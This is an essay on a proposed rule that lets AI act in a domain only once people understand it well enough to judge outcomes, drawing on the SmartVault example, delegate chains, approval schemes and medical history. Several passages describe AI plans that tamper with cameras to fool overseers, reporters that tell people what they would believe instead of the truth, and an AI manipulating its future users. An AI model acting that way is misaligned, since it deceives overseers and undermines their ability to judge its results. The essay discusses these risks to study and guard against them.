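# Letting AI act in new domains only as fast as people come to understand them

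## What the understanding requirement is and the problem it answers

The understanding requirement is a proposed rule that an advanced AI system may act in a domain only after people understand that domain well enough to judge the outcomes. Once they do, the system can work at any speed. Until then, it may study the domain, explain it and answer questions, but it may not change anything. The rule is meant to keep human concepts such as health or consent usable as the world changes, so that people continue to decide what counts as a good result.

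In this rule, a *domain* is a class of actions and consequences that people judge with one shared set of concepts. Domains are narrower than academic subjects. For example, setting a broken leg and altering a person's moods both belong to medicine, but people judge them by different standards. An *outcome* is what an action brings about in the world, not what a camera or questionnaire records of it. A concept is *determinate* in a given case when informed people would apply it the same way, so that a question using it has a right answer. *Understanding* is the ability to explain, predict and contest claims about a domain, not just being told that they are true.

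Heidari and Mohseni (2026) define scientific understanding in nearly these terms in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, and two features of their account also apply here. Understanding belongs to a community, so no one person has to grasp a whole domain as long as the community's members can together check and challenge what they hear. It also includes the ability to reject a claim, so people do not gain understanding just by receiving a correct answer from a reliable machine.

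### The SmartVault

The problem behind the rule is clearest in work on a related question, how to get an AI system to tell people what it knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, whose sensors and actuators protect a diamond from thieves. The owners can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the machinery, so they train an AI to run it.

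The core of this AI is a predictor that takes in what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would show afterwards. The owners look at predicted videos and mark the ones they like, and a second model learns to imitate their marks. A search procedure then tries many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video gets the best score from the second model.

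The owners can follow some of these sequences, but many are too complicated, and those may include a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera. Either plan would produce a video of a diamond sitting safely on its pedestal, so the search would not favor a plan that really keeps the diamond there. More cameras might help for a while, but the owners would be adding them to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it.

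Still, the predictor got the video right, so it must represent the theft somewhere in its internal state. Christiano and colleagues want to train a *reporter*, an added component that answers questions from that state. But the owners can train it only on cases where they know the answer, and two different reporters would score equally well on those. One translates the predictor's knowledge into human terms, and the other works out what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when a plan is good enough to fool people, which is when the owners need the truth. Christiano and colleagues tried a series of training strategies and found a way each could fail.

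This trouble arises even over a question with a right answer, since everybody knows what it means for a diamond to be missing. Christiano and colleagues deliberately keep to such questions. They define *narrow* elicitation as getting honest answers to questions people already understand, and only where the answer would be unambiguous to anyone who knew what was going on. They don't require the AI to report events beyond human comprehension, and they think there is a good chance that narrow elicitation is enough for safety. If an AI keeps people safe and gives them room to grow wiser, people can leave the hard questions about what they want to their future selves. Borderline cases do not worry Christiano and colleagues much, because by the time it is unclear whether people are alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong.

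The understanding requirement addresses a limit of narrow elicitation, which works only while people's existing concepts can describe the world. A powerful AI could change the world so much that those concepts no longer clearly apply, without lying and perhaps without meaning or doing any harm. For example, an excellent new medicine might be enough to make "healthy" ambiguous. Holding the AI back in unfamiliar domains is a way to give people time to develop the concepts they need.

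### Questions that lose their answers

Suppose people ask an AI to put a strawberry on a plate and it builds one from scratch. Christiano and colleagues do not expect even an honest AI to say whether the object is really a strawberry, because nobody has ever settled which patterns of atoms count. Nobody needed to, as long as strawberries came from strawberry plants. The researchers suggest asking about the object's past instead, such as whether it came off a plant and whether that plant grew from the seed of another. If so, the chain leads back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual, and there is no doubt that it was a strawberry plant. People who want an ordinary strawberry can therefore make sure they get one. If the strawberry was built from scratch, people learn from the same questions only that something strange has happened, and they still have to work out what to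 make of it.

In another of their examples, the AI knows that viruses cause influenza, while its overseers blame miasma, the bad air that doctors once thought caused epidemics. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the AI should agree that miasma was present, because something real lies behind the pattern the overseers use the word to describe. If someone poisoned the guests, it should say no, even though the pattern looks the same. The mistaken theory works tolerably well in these cases. But Christiano and colleagues admit that the boundaries are fuzzy, and they would not count a miasma case as a failure of a training method, because the overseers' theory is too thin to support unambiguous statements.

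The example can be taken a step further than they take it by letting the AI act. It installs lamps that destroy viruses but leave the stench, and the next winter nobody falls ill. In the overseers' experience, foul air and contagion had always occurred together, so nobody had needed to say which of the two "miasma" meant. Last winter, people could answer well enough whether the miasma was gone. Now that the AI has successfully removed the contagion but not the foul air, that question has no right answer.

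The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this feature of concepts *open texture*. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) explains that neither the facts nor anything speakers have said or done so far determines whether such a word applies to certain new cases. An AI that honestly reports everything it knows about the lamps and the viruses still can't report whether such a word applies to them, because no answer exists. It can only pick an answer on people's behalf or guess which one they would pick.

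### A treatment that changes what patients want

In a hypothetical case closer to ordinary life, an AI system designs a treatment for long-standing depression. Patients who take it sleep, eat and go back to work, but they also want different things than before. One teacher had hoped to recover for the sake of her pupils and her music, and now neither matters to her. She is content to spend her free time walking alone and would not take her old wants back, though before the treatment she would have refused to exchange them for her new ones. She is worse off judged by what she wanted before the treatment and better off judged by what she wants now, and brain scans cannot settle which judgment is right.

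A larger trial may not decide it either. Experimenters assign people at random to a treated and an untreated group so that any difference in results must come from the treatment. Paul and Healy argue in *Transformative Treatments* that a treatment that radically changes the people who receive it creates a mismatch between the populations that the experiment's evidence about cause and effect does not reveal. The trial can show that mood scores rose, but it may not show whether the scores still measure what the patients came for.

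Milder versions of the puzzle already occur in clinics. Researchers are testing deep brain stimulation, which delivers current to the brain through implanted electrodes, on severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, a study based on interviews with 18 patients, describes one who felt much better despite spending about as many hours on compulsions as before. Another still washed with boiling water but now sang while doing it. The researchers concluded that their field needs a debate on "what counts as being a responder". According to *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, medical ethics may also give doctors too little guidance when a patient decides one thing with the stimulation on and another with it off. The same article cites limited evidence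 that these patients change their behaviour without fundamentally changing their values, so the invented treatment goes well beyond the documented cases.

### Mechanism and outcome

Judging what a treatment does for people is different from knowing how it works. Heidari and Mohseni point out that doctors used general anesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of its mechanism, and still prescribe lithium without one. People still knew that anesthesia had worked if the patient felt nothing during the operation and woke up afterwards. The understanding requirement would have allowed both treatments, because it requires people to understand the outcome, and to understand the mechanism only where they cannot judge the outcome without it.

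Two cases from Christiano and colleagues help to locate that line. In both, tiny machines have taken over part of Bob's brain. In the first, Alice asks Bob for a random number between one and ten, and he says "seven". People have no particular expectations about how someone arrives at a random number, so the machines make no difference to anything they could have judged. In the second, Alice asks for the capital of France, and Bob says "Paris". People assume that Bob remembers the answer, which partly means that he learned it once and has just recalled it. If a machine computed the answer and worked his neurons to produce the word, that assumption is false, and nobody can tell from the word alone.

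Like "Paris", the teacher's contentment could have come about in more than one way. She may have come to prefer solitude because, with the depression gone, she could see her life clearly, or the drug may have dulled all her attachments. Most people would call the change a benefit in the first case but hesitate in the second, so to judge this treatment they would need to know something about how it works, though hardly every detail of its chemistry.

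### How a staged version would proceed

In a staged version of the requirement, the AI gains permission gradually. At first it may study the treatment but not give it to anyone. It runs simulations, works out which wants tend to change and why, and presents its explanations to clinicians, patients and critics, who look for flaws in them. These people also test their own understanding by trying to predict what a given patient will care about after treatment. If they can't, they do not yet understand the treatment, however well the AI understands it.

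The next step is a small trial in volunteers, using doses that wear off. Pugh (2019), in *No going back?*, distinguishes changes that are only temporary from changes that people can also control. A cold passes, but nobody can switch it off, whereas many effects of brain stimulation stop when the patient or doctor turns off the current. Such control would limit the harm from the invented treatment and let volunteers judge both sets of wants while holding each in turn. The protection is imperfect because, as Pugh concedes, some effects of brain stimulation do not depend on the current, such as tissue damage from the electrodes. A volunteer whose wants have changed may also no longer want to change back, a risk specific to treatments like this one.

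The trial leads to new concepts, which people have to invent. Shapiro and Roberts observe that when speakers meet a case nobody foresaw, they can decide whether the old word applies, let it take several senses, or coin new terms, as with "biological mother" and "gestational mother" once technology made it possible for these to be different women. For the treatment, people might stop asking whether a patient "benefited" and instead ask separately whether the suffering ended, and whether the patient would have agreed in advance to the change in wants and still endorses it after some weeks off the drug. These questions have answers in the teacher's case, though some answers may favor the treatment and others may not.

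Shapiro (2025) recounts a precedent from geometry in *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories*. Since antiquity, mathematicians had proved theorems about polyhedra, solids with flat faces, without a definition that covered every case. Euler's formula for polyhedra is V − E + F = 2, where V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The formula fails for a solid shaped like a picture frame, and earlier usage of the word "polyhedron" didn't settle whether the frame was a counterexample or not a polyhedron at all. Some mathematicians restricted the theorem to well-behaved solids, others looked for a more general theorem, and they learned a good deal about space from both efforts.

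The precedent also counts against reading the requirement too strictly. Euclid and his successors did excellent work with a concept that didn't settle every case, and Shapiro and Roberts note that some open texture can remain after any repair. An AI that had to wait for concepts with no possible gaps would wait forever. The workable standard is that the concepts be determinate for the cases the permission covers.

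The wider permission then covers only those cases. The AI might treat adults who agreed beforehand to the kind of change they are about to undergo. It could not yet treat children or use any new drug that changes what people want in a direction the trial never explored. For these, the sequence would start again with study.

### Permission for a domain and approval of an action

The requirement governs permission for a whole class of actions, unlike the familiar safeguard in which a person approves each thing an AI does. Approving each action would not protect the owners of the SmartVault, who could watch every predicted video and still approve the theft. A clinician could likewise sign every prescription for the depression drug without a settled idea of what a good result would be.

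Once people can judge a domain, they don't need to inspect every action in it. *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026), a review of climate studies, applied a modest version of the rule "Delegate what we can judge well". It used an AI to decide from titles and abstracts which of thousands of papers met the criteria for inclusion. The criteria were clear enough for a reviewer to evaluate any one of the AI's decisions, but checking all of them by hand would have cancelled most of the time saved.

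Giving an AI permission one domain at a time works only if people can notice where one domain ends and another begins. That is easy for screening papers, where the boundary is plain. In medicine, though, an AI with permission to treat depression might prescribe a drug that changes what patients want, simply because it raises mood scores, and no single prescription would look like a step into a new domain.

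### Three positions and four disputes

People hold three different views on whether to adopt such a rule, which the treatment can illustrate. Those who would *wait for understanding* would limit it to study and small trials until people can say what benefit means for a patient whose wants have changed. Those who would *act on tested results* would prescribe it once good trials had shown that it relieves depression safely. They would treat that result as a verified finding, meaning one that accepted methods have confirmed to be correct, whether or not anyone can say why it holds. Advocates of *decoupling* would have AI systems act and compete on people's behalf at full speed while people deliberate separately, so that the competition does not shape their conclusions about the treatment or anything else.

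These camps disagree about whether anyone can test that people understand a domain, and about how fast people learn compared with how fast AI makes discoveries. They also disagree about how much people could speed up their learning, and about whether such a restriction could survive competition from those who ignore it.

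## The case for waiting until people understand

People can judge some things long before they can judge others. Almost anyone can tell whether they ate, slept and stayed out of danger yesterday, but hardly anyone could say whether a society a century from now, with unfamiliar technology and perhaps unfamiliar minds, would be a good one. An AI that acted on today's opinions about that society would be relying on guesses, and people who later learned better might be unable to undo the results. If the AI instead kept people safe and their options open, they would lose time but could still choose once they understood more.

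Christiano and colleagues develop this argument in an appendix on how a person might direct an AI whose plans they cannot follow. They offer it as a sketch, not fully precise or necessarily desirable, of how an AI could be safe to use even if it answered only narrow questions. Mark Xu, one of the three co-authors, added a reason for waiting in a comment on *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center post that announced their work. Xu wrote that the world might become strange much faster than people can understand it, so AI systems should give people "a locally understandable environment in which to deliberate".

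### The chain of delegates

Suppose an AI honestly answers any question that its user already understands and that has a clear answer. The user would like to ask how good an action's consequences would be, but that question is too hard, because judging a distant future would take facts and concepts that people do not yet have. For example, Christiano and colleagues doubt that people today have the concepts to tell whether an alien form of life matters morally.

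The proposal replaces the hard question of where an action leads in the long run with a long series of easier ones. The AI considers many possible actions, each leading to a future that contains a later version of the user. The user compares these versions only 24 hours ahead. For example, the AI locks the door in one future but not in another. By asking the AI questions, the user learns that the person behind the locked door got fed and the other missed a meal. The user then chooses which of the two to trust with the next decision, and the chosen person is called H1.

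H1 then picks H2 from the same set of possible futures. Because H1 does not exist yet, the AI has to predict what H1 would say. H2 picks H3, and the process continues for a long time until it reaches a final delegate, Hlimit. The AI then takes the action today that it predicts Hlimit would like best.

By default, users pick near-future versions of themselves, because they trust people who resemble them. They can also pick someone else, for instance if they are about to die or think another person would decide more wisely. Other AI systems could help by debating which candidate deserves trust, as long as each debater backs its predictions with the same kind of honest answers. A firm or a neighborhood could also use the procedure.

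People learn as the chain continues. Today's user cannot tell whether the invented treatment for depression, which changes what patients want, benefits anyone. But they can tell whether tomorrow's version of themselves will be well fed and free to study the question. After years of this, a later delegate may have the concepts to judge the treatment, and today's user will have relied on that judgment without making it themselves.

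Christiano and colleagues also want the AI to anticipate what later delegates would regret and act on it early, though they admit that this complicates the scheme. For example, a later delegate might find that the AI has no way to get food for the night and wish it had acted differently. Another complication is that the AI cannot know which future will follow an action, so the user is choosing a probability distribution over delegates, who may disagree about whom to trust next. Christiano and colleagues leave open how to combine the delegates' opinions.

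The scheme only requires the AI to recognize that future people will be unhappy if they end up without power over their own affairs. It does not require a detailed prediction of what people will think generations from now, which no AI could make. The AI can keep people safe, gather influence on their behalf, and use that influence once they have worked out what they want. An unaligned AI, whose goals conflict with people's, would face a similar planning problem, because it would gather resources for future copies of itself, which would gather more for still later copies. Christiano and colleagues hope that an equally capable AI could do the same for a chain of people.

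### What the chain takes for granted

Christiano and colleagues list four assumptions that the proposal needs in order to be reasonable:

1. An AI can fairly easily keep people safe and relatively happy while it pursues complex plans to gain influence and keep options open.
2. People accept a future in which AI systems "mostly wait for future humans to figure out what is good" and meanwhile provide the basics, as current moral views define them. Providing the basics must also be compatible with acquiring resources and keeping people safe.
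3. The AI can do basic reasoning about what people want and what future people will say.
4. The people in the chain are basically reasonable and can do basic reasoning about their situation.

The second assumption involves waiting, and people may well reject it. Someone with a disease that an AI could cure next year has little reason to be content with the basics while others deliberate.

Charlie Steiner questioned something close to the fourth in the discussion below the Alignment Research Center post. Steiner did not object to relying on a set of judgments at which people are basically competent, but worried about assuming competence in every judgment of interest until something goes wrong. The 24-hour limit helps by keeping each judgment close to what people do every day. Still, each delegate has to decide whom to trust, which is harder than noticing a missed meal.

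Before any of the four, the chain assumes that the AI answers honestly. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no training strategy based on feedback can guarantee this if the strategy depends only on how the AI behaves. They describe an AI that answers questions about the weather. Its developers have measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, so they can grade its answers about those, but they have no measurements of sunshine and cannot grade its answers about that directly. As with the two reporters in the SmartVault, good grades cannot show whether the AI is honest, even if every grade is correct.

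The chain remains possible despite the theorem, because such training might still produce an honest AI, although developers could not be certain that it had. They might also use methods that depend on how the AI computes its answers, such as penalizing answers that take too much computation. Christiano and colleagues explored this approach, among others, without solving the problem. The case for the chain therefore still depends on the AI being honest.

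### Waiting while gaining influence

On large questions, the chain in effect requires people to understand before the AI acts. The AI waits until there are people who can judge what a good future is, rather than deciding this itself and bringing that future about. Meanwhile, it works to ensure that such people will exist and can act on their conclusions.

In the meantime, however, the AI may carry out plans too complex for anyone to follow, as long as people stay safe and keep control of what it gains. For example, it might buy power plants and trade electricity in ways no regulator can follow, so that its users can afford whatever they later decide to do. The understanding requirement would forbid this until people could judge how such trading affects everyone else.

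Christiano and colleagues allow the AI this freedom because they expect it to have rivals. They write that it needs to plan for the far future only if it competes with unaligned AI that seeks power. If no AI could gain lasting influence, theirs could focus on near-term concerns. So without such rivals, the chain and the requirement would permit much the same things.

The chain also includes no test of understanding. A delegate earns trust by finishing the day in good condition, and nobody checks what the delegate has learned. Christiano and colleagues would even let people in the chain hand a decision to a machine instead of a later self, whereas under the understanding requirement a machine's understanding of a domain could not replace people's own.

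### How the chain could go wrong

Small risks of error might accumulate. Suppose that each day's choice of delegate carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious mistake that nobody ever corrects. The chance of getting through a year without one is 0.9999³⁶⁵, or about 96 percent. Over fifty years, with 18,250 choices, it falls to about 16 percent.

Christiano and colleagues accept this risk as reasonable and practically unavoidable. People's daily choices already affect who they will be tomorrow, so anyone who hopes to grow wiser depends on the same "bucket brigade", with or without AI. The AI only helps bring about the tomorrow that the person would pick. Future people could also build new tools, including other kinds of AI, and could spend many generations on the task. If they cannot work out what to do, Christiano and colleagues see no hope of a solution.

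This reply shows at most that the chain is no worse than ordinary life, and Christiano and colleagues concede that it's unclear whether either leads somewhere good. The chain may even be worse. In ordinary life, people choose among the few tomorrows they can imagine and bring about themselves, but an AI could search through millions, and the candidate who looks best may do so because of a flaw that the user can't see. Christiano and colleagues mention this danger briefly and suggest that the user could then trust a range of candidates instead of a single favorite. On the other hand, the fifty-year figure is too pessimistic if later delegates can notice and repair mistakes, as people often do.

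Manipulation is harder to repair, because its victims may never notice it. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a person watches a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer whose only aim is to fill the world with paperclips. Five years later, the person decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their time to making them. Nothing in those five years seems wrong to the person. An AI that goes by the person's final conclusions will count the result as a success and have no reason to warn anyone about the advertisement.

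The remedy does not require anyone to understand how the advertisement works. Beforehand, the person had no strong preference among the many advertisements they could have watched, so the AI can ask what they would have concluded after each one. Almost all of these versions of the person think a world of paperclips would be bad, and only the version who saw the marketer's choice disagrees. The AI goes by the usual conclusion and treats the odd one as suspect.

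To protect people from a real attacker, the AI would have to consider what the attacker could have done as well as its own possible actions. Christiano and colleagues do not know whether an AI could answer such questions, even if it were honest. The remedy also depends on manipulation being rare. If every advertisement pushed people toward the same opinion, the usual conclusion would be the manipulated one. This may be realistic, since companies and political parties already compete to influence what people want.

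The AI might itself manipulate its future users, because pleasing them could be easier than gaining them real influence. Christiano and colleagues propose having people in one possible future judge a different one, so that the AI would gain nothing by making the people in a future easy to satisfy. But the judges would have to rely on the AI's answers about a world they do not live in, and they might not want the same things as the people who do.

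Another example involves no manipulator. Suppose that a slight change in the composition or pressure of the air people are adapted to does no obvious harm but slowly deranges their thinking. By the time their conclusions have gone wrong, life has changed so much that an observer from today couldn't tell. The remedy for the advertisement, in which the AI goes by the usual conclusion, would make matters worse. Most possible atmospheres would eventually drive people mad, and ordinary air is one of the few exceptions, so the usual conclusion would be one that mad people reach.

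Christiano and colleagues therefore think that if one set of conditions most resembles those in which people have always lived, the AI should favor what people conclude there over the usual conclusion. The AI can do this without knowing why air affects reasoning. They don't want it to favor whatever would have happened without its help, because that may include manipulation by other people.

They recommend that the AI act slowly and conservatively where it is unsure. The AI could shield people from some changes, or agree with other AI systems to change things gradually. They think fairly simple reasoning would be enough at first, since the air, unlike the marketer, isn't trying to outwit anyone. They regard the problem as a challenge any fast-changing society would face, more than a fault in AI design.

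This part of the appendix comes closest to the understanding requirement, since it has the AI hold back changes whose effects on people's judgment nobody can yet assess. It is also in tension with the rest of the plan, because an AI that has to match the influence of unaligned rivals may need new industries and technology, which could alter the conditions it is trying to keep familiar.

### Approval from someone who understands

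John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, described a more practical form of waiting in a short talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2023). He worried about what might happen even if AI systems basically do what people intend. Once AI systems outperform people at nearly every job and decide faster, companies will have strong economic reasons to let AI run them, and militaries and governments might follow.

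Schulman proposed that an AI should have to ask a person for approval before any consequential action. The person would have to understand why the AI wants to act and what the costs and benefits are, rather than just click "Okay", so the AI might first have to teach them the background and then quiz them. Schulman called this restriction a leash, although the AI would enforce it on itself. Somebody would have to define which actions are consequential, and Schulman suggested transactions above a certain value and decisions that significantly affect a person, such as firing them.

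Suppose an AI running a warehouse wants to dismiss the night supervisor. It explains to the owner what the supervisor does, why the job is no longer needed and what could go wrong. It then asks the owner who would deal with a fire alarm at three in the morning. If the owner can't answer, the AI has to explain further or drop the plan.

Schulman argued that developers could begin at once because having an assistant ask for approval first already helps with security. An assistant that asks before it spends money or gives a password to another site is harder for criminals to exploit. He thought a working version would be challenging but possible with the alignment methods of 2023.

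The proposal depends on AI systems being good teachers, a hope that Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* expresses for an earlier approval scheme. AI systems would have to be nearly as good at explaining why they want to do something as at choosing what to do, though explaining might take longer. The explanations would also have to be rigorous enough to separate correct actions from incorrect ones. If they aren't, the quiz gives little protection, because it shows only that the warehouse owner understands the AI's account of the night shift, and that account may leave out something the supervisor does.

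Schulman introduced the idea as deeply flawed, partly because it would slow everything down and companies would face pressure to abandon it. Schulman thought it was a more serious flaw that regulators would face pressure to stop AI from doing things it should be allowed to do. New York's subway trains still have conductors, Schulman said, because the conductors' union lobbied for them, and every occupation might seek similar protection. People would then miss many of the benefits of AI.

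In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Schulman said people might still want to make the important decisions for a time, even once AI systems could run a successful business alone. Schulman thought companies run by AI would probably look better in the short term but still have serious problems, and might fail badly in unusual situations. Schulman could accept such companies if AI systems proved better at running everything, completely benevolent and more accountable than people, but thought this was a long way off. On this view, the waiting could end because the AI has become trustworthy, whereas in the chain of delegates the AI is honest from the start and the waiting ends when people have learned enough to decide.

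### From single actions to whole domains

Schulman's rule applies to one action at a time, so an AI could follow it while changing a domain in ways nobody has considered. The warehouse owner might understand and approve each of forty dismissals, then find that no employee knows how the warehouse works. The rule can also miss small actions entirely. A single prescription for the depression drug might never count as consequential, even though a million of them could change what a population wants. A rule for domains would have to depend on the kind of action as well as its size.

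The quiz would change too. The owner needs to understand the reasons for one dismissal to approve it, but to open a domain, people would have to judge cases the AI had not explained to them, since most of its later actions would be like that. Someone other than the AI would also have to set some of the questions, in case its teaching had gaps.

Teaching people a whole domain before the AI acts in it can take less time than having them approve each action, if the AI acts often enough. Suppose that teaching someone enough to approve a single action takes half an hour. Ten thousand actions then take 5,000 hours. If twenty people instead spend 100 hours each learning to judge the whole domain, they use 2,000 hours, and the AI can then act without asking. Learning the domain first therefore saves time once the AI takes more than 4,000 actions, and the saving grows with every further action.

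Wrongly opening a domain can do more harm than wrongly approving one action, because it lets through every bad action of that kind until someone notices. Sharvesh and Levinstein (2025) argue that a decision to delegate should weigh how far an agent's values differ from one's own, how accurate its beliefs are and which acts are available to it. They set a near-perfect standard for trusting an agent with any problem at all, but distinguish this from narrower delegation. Opening a domain requires less trust than that, but more than approving one action. People can therefore open a domain to an imperfect AI, but they have more reason to begin with domains where they can reverse its actions.

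Schulman's worry about regulators looks somewhat different at this level. People know what a safe, punctual train is, so a rule based on understanding gives no reason to keep conductors on the subway. It would let AI run the trains, and anyone who wanted to protect the conductors' jobs would have to argue for that openly. A union could still claim that the public does not yet understand trains without conductors well enough, and regulators would find that hard to reject without a way to test it.

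## The case for acting on tested results before anyone understands them

An AI might propose a plan that would work even though nobody can follow the reasons for it. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Paul Christiano, who later co-wrote the report on the SmartVault, imagined an AI that defends a particle accelerator design with an inscrutable argument about physics. People could approve the design and see whether it has good consequences. If they refused because they didn't understand it, Christiano warned, they would be "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things" the AI could do.

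People who favor acting on tested results would build the accelerator, or at least a small one, and measure what it does. In their view, a good result is no worse for being unexplained, and a test can reveal it long before anyone can explain it. The accelerator is a good example for them because physicists know what they want from one and can measure whether the beam reaches the intended energy. The understanding requirement might permit it for the same reason. When the requirement forbids a plan, it does so only until people learn enough to judge the outcome, so the ban is permanent only if they can never learn to judge it.

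Christiano was not satisfied with either option. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he was seriously concerned about rewarding an AI for a simple consequence, such as a company's profit, regardless of how it makes decisions. He hoped instead that a second AI could attack the proposal while the first defended it, and that a person who could not assess the physics alone could still judge the debate. But whether the truthful side would usually win was an open question, and he found it intimidating to picture a smart judge who knows no calculus deciding between two quantum physicists. If debate fails, people again have to choose between testing the plan and refusing it.

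### A test for handing research to AI

Heidari and Mohseni explain in detail how people could use results they do not understand without giving up on understanding them. They suppose that AI comes to do the main work of science faster, more accurately and with less bias than people, and ask why people should still do any of it. They answer that science also exists to give communities a lasting, shared understanding of the world, in the service of human ends. They value this understanding for its own sake, and because people who have it can notice and correct failures, including those of the AI systems they rely on. They add that a society cannot govern itself by knowledge it is unable to contest.

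From this they derive a two-part test for delegating a research task to AI. The first part, *human understanding*, allows delegation only if scientists as a community can still make sense of the results on their own, defend them and argue against them, and will keep the skills to do so. The second part, *human direction*, requires that accountable people judge which questions matter and what findings mean for human ends. The institutions and communities that research affects would set its goals and uses, while researchers would be responsible for hypotheses, methods and interpretations.

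Understanding has three dimensions in this test. Suppose an AI works out how a new antibiotic kills bacteria. Pharmacologists have *comprehension* if they can explain the claim, its assumptions and its limits. They have *critical assessment* if they can challenge the account and reject it when it is wrong. Their field has *capability retention* if its members could continue such work without that particular AI. Heidari and Mohseni think people who rely too heavily on AI can often still follow an explanation, but easily lose the ability to criticize it or to work without AI.

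How much of a study an AI may carry out depends on where the understanding comes from. In a review of existing research, most of the understanding comes from putting the findings together, so an AI can search for papers and screen them. An ethnographer learns about a community through relationships with its members, so an AI that took over the interviews would change the research. AI can do much of the checking, but researchers should make the final judgment about what their results mean. Heidari and Mohseni would test whether scientists can defend their work without AI in examinations, talks and replies to reviewers, because nobody can see whether a scientist thought about a result before asking an AI.

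### Verified and understood findings

These restrictions apply to how people do and record research, not to which technologies society may use. A treatment that has worked in clinical trials can go to patients while scientists are still trying to explain why it works. Heidari and Mohseni call such a result a verified finding, and an *understood finding* once members of the community can also explain, defend and contest it.

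Researchers can verify a finding by reproducing their own results, having others replicate them, or having a computer check a formal proof, even one that nobody yet understands. None of these methods guarantees that the finding is true. A replication shows that a result is robust, and a proof checker shows only that a conclusion follows from the formal statements people or machines gave it.

If AI produces verified findings faster than people can absorb them, the share that anyone understands will fall. Heidari and Mohseni propose four rules for managing the gap:

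- *Labeling.* When a paper reports a result found by AI, it discloses whether anyone can explain the result.
- *Dependence.* Researchers who base an argument on a finding nobody understands admit it, to keep such findings from spreading through the literature as if people understood them.
- *Building understanding.* Explaining a verified finding counts as research in its own right, which funders should pay for and institutions should credit.
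- *Priority.* This work begins with findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, findings that many others depend on, and findings that bear on human direction.

Suppose trials show that a blood pressure drug designed by AI prevents strokes, but nobody knows why. Doctors may prescribe it at once. The researchers who report the trials say in their paper that the result is unexplained, and researchers who later use it to argue for treating children say so again. Funders then pay pharmacologists to explain the drug before they pay anyone to explain an equally puzzling result about beetle wings.

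Heidari and Mohseni recognize that insisting on human-led research could lead to deaths if AI alone would find a cure years sooner. They reply in part that doctors need not wait for an explanation before using the cure. They also point out that a society is less able to anticipate, contest and correct the consequences of using what it does not understand. But they concede that some of the harm remains, because money spent explaining treatments that already work can't be spent finding new ones.

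For emergencies, the proposal adds an urgent-need track that lets research skip the work of understanding. In a fast-moving epidemic, scientists might leave both the experiments and their interpretation entirely to AI. The stakes must be exceptional, and the people affected or their legitimate representatives must decide democratically whether to suspend that work. They must also disclose the suspension and give priority to understanding the results later. Throughout, accountable people still choose the questions and decide what the answers mean for human ends. Since democratic decisions take time, a society would probably need to agree on how to use the track before an emergency began.

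Using a tested treatment requires no such exception. Heidari and Mohseni are therefore stricter about research than the understanding requirement, which lets an AI do research freely, and more permissive about action.

### Anesthesia

General anesthesia is one of the two treatments cited as precedents for acting on tested results before anyone understands them. William Morton used ether successfully in 1846. Around 1900, Hans Meyer and Charles Overton found that the more easily an anesthetic dissolves in fat, the stronger it is. This suggested that anesthetics work by dissolving in the fatty membranes of nerve cells and disturbing them.

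The theory dominated for many decades, according to *Are volatile anesthetics neuroprotective or neurotoxic?*, but several findings did not fit it. Some anesthetics come in mirror-image forms that dissolve in fat equally well but differ in strength. Other compounds resemble anesthetics in structure and dissolve similarly but do not put people to sleep. In 1984 Nicholas Franks and Bill Lieb found Meyer and Overton's pattern in a firefly protein that contained no fat, which turned attention to proteins. *Touch, light, wounding*, a review of how anesthetics affect plants, describes the mechanism as still unclear. Doctors have therefore used anesthetics for about 180 years without a clear explanation of how they work, longer than the "more than a century" that Heidari and Mohseni mention.

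Surgeons could use anesthesia without understanding how it works because they could see the result within hours, but nobody has precisely defined that result. *Towards Quantum-Chemical Modeling of the Activity of Anesthetic Compounds* lists three usual signs of anesthesia: the patient loses consciousness, does not respond to a painful stimulus and remembers nothing. A patient who felt everything but could neither move nor remember it would show two of these signs. Nobody has to decide which sign matters as long as all three occur together.

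Slow or subtle effects are harder to judge from test results alone. Studies conflict on whether anesthetics harm or protect nerve cells, and more tests of the same kind may not settle the question. *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics* argues that researchers need to understand the molecular mechanisms to make sense of the contradictions.

### Lithium

The history of lithium is better documented and less reassuring. In 1949 the Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported that ten patients with mania had improved quickly and dramatically on it. According to *The Rise of a Legend* (Fountoulakis, 2025), Cade had reached the drug through a series of mistakes. He thought a poison in the body caused mania, and he injected patients' urine into guinea pigs to look for it. In the process he noticed that lithium made the animals calm, but they were probably showing early signs of lithium poisoning.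 *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?* (Belmaker, 2025) suggests that the discovery could be called "a comedy of errors".

Cade's first patient, known as WB, died of lithium poisoning in May 1950. Heart patients who used lithium as a substitute for table salt were dying of it too. Cade gave up on the drug, but Edward Trautner and Charles Noack at the University of Melbourne found they could use it more safely by measuring the lithium in patients' blood and adjusting the doses. None of their 100 patients died or suffered serious poisoning, even though the researchers still didn't know how lithium worked.

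In a trial published in 1954, the Danish physician Mogens Schou assigned manic patients to lithium or a placebo by flipping a coin. In a 1967 study that Schou ran with Poul Baastrup, patients relapsed every 8 months on average before treatment and every 60 to 85 months on lithium. Their time in mania fell from 13 weeks a year to less than two. Critics at the Maudsley, a London psychiatric hospital, called the drug's preventive effect a myth because the study lacked proper controls. Fountoulakis thinks the critics were probably right about the methods of the time, though wrong about lithium. A double-blind trial confirmed the effect in 1970, and the United States approved the drug for mania that year.

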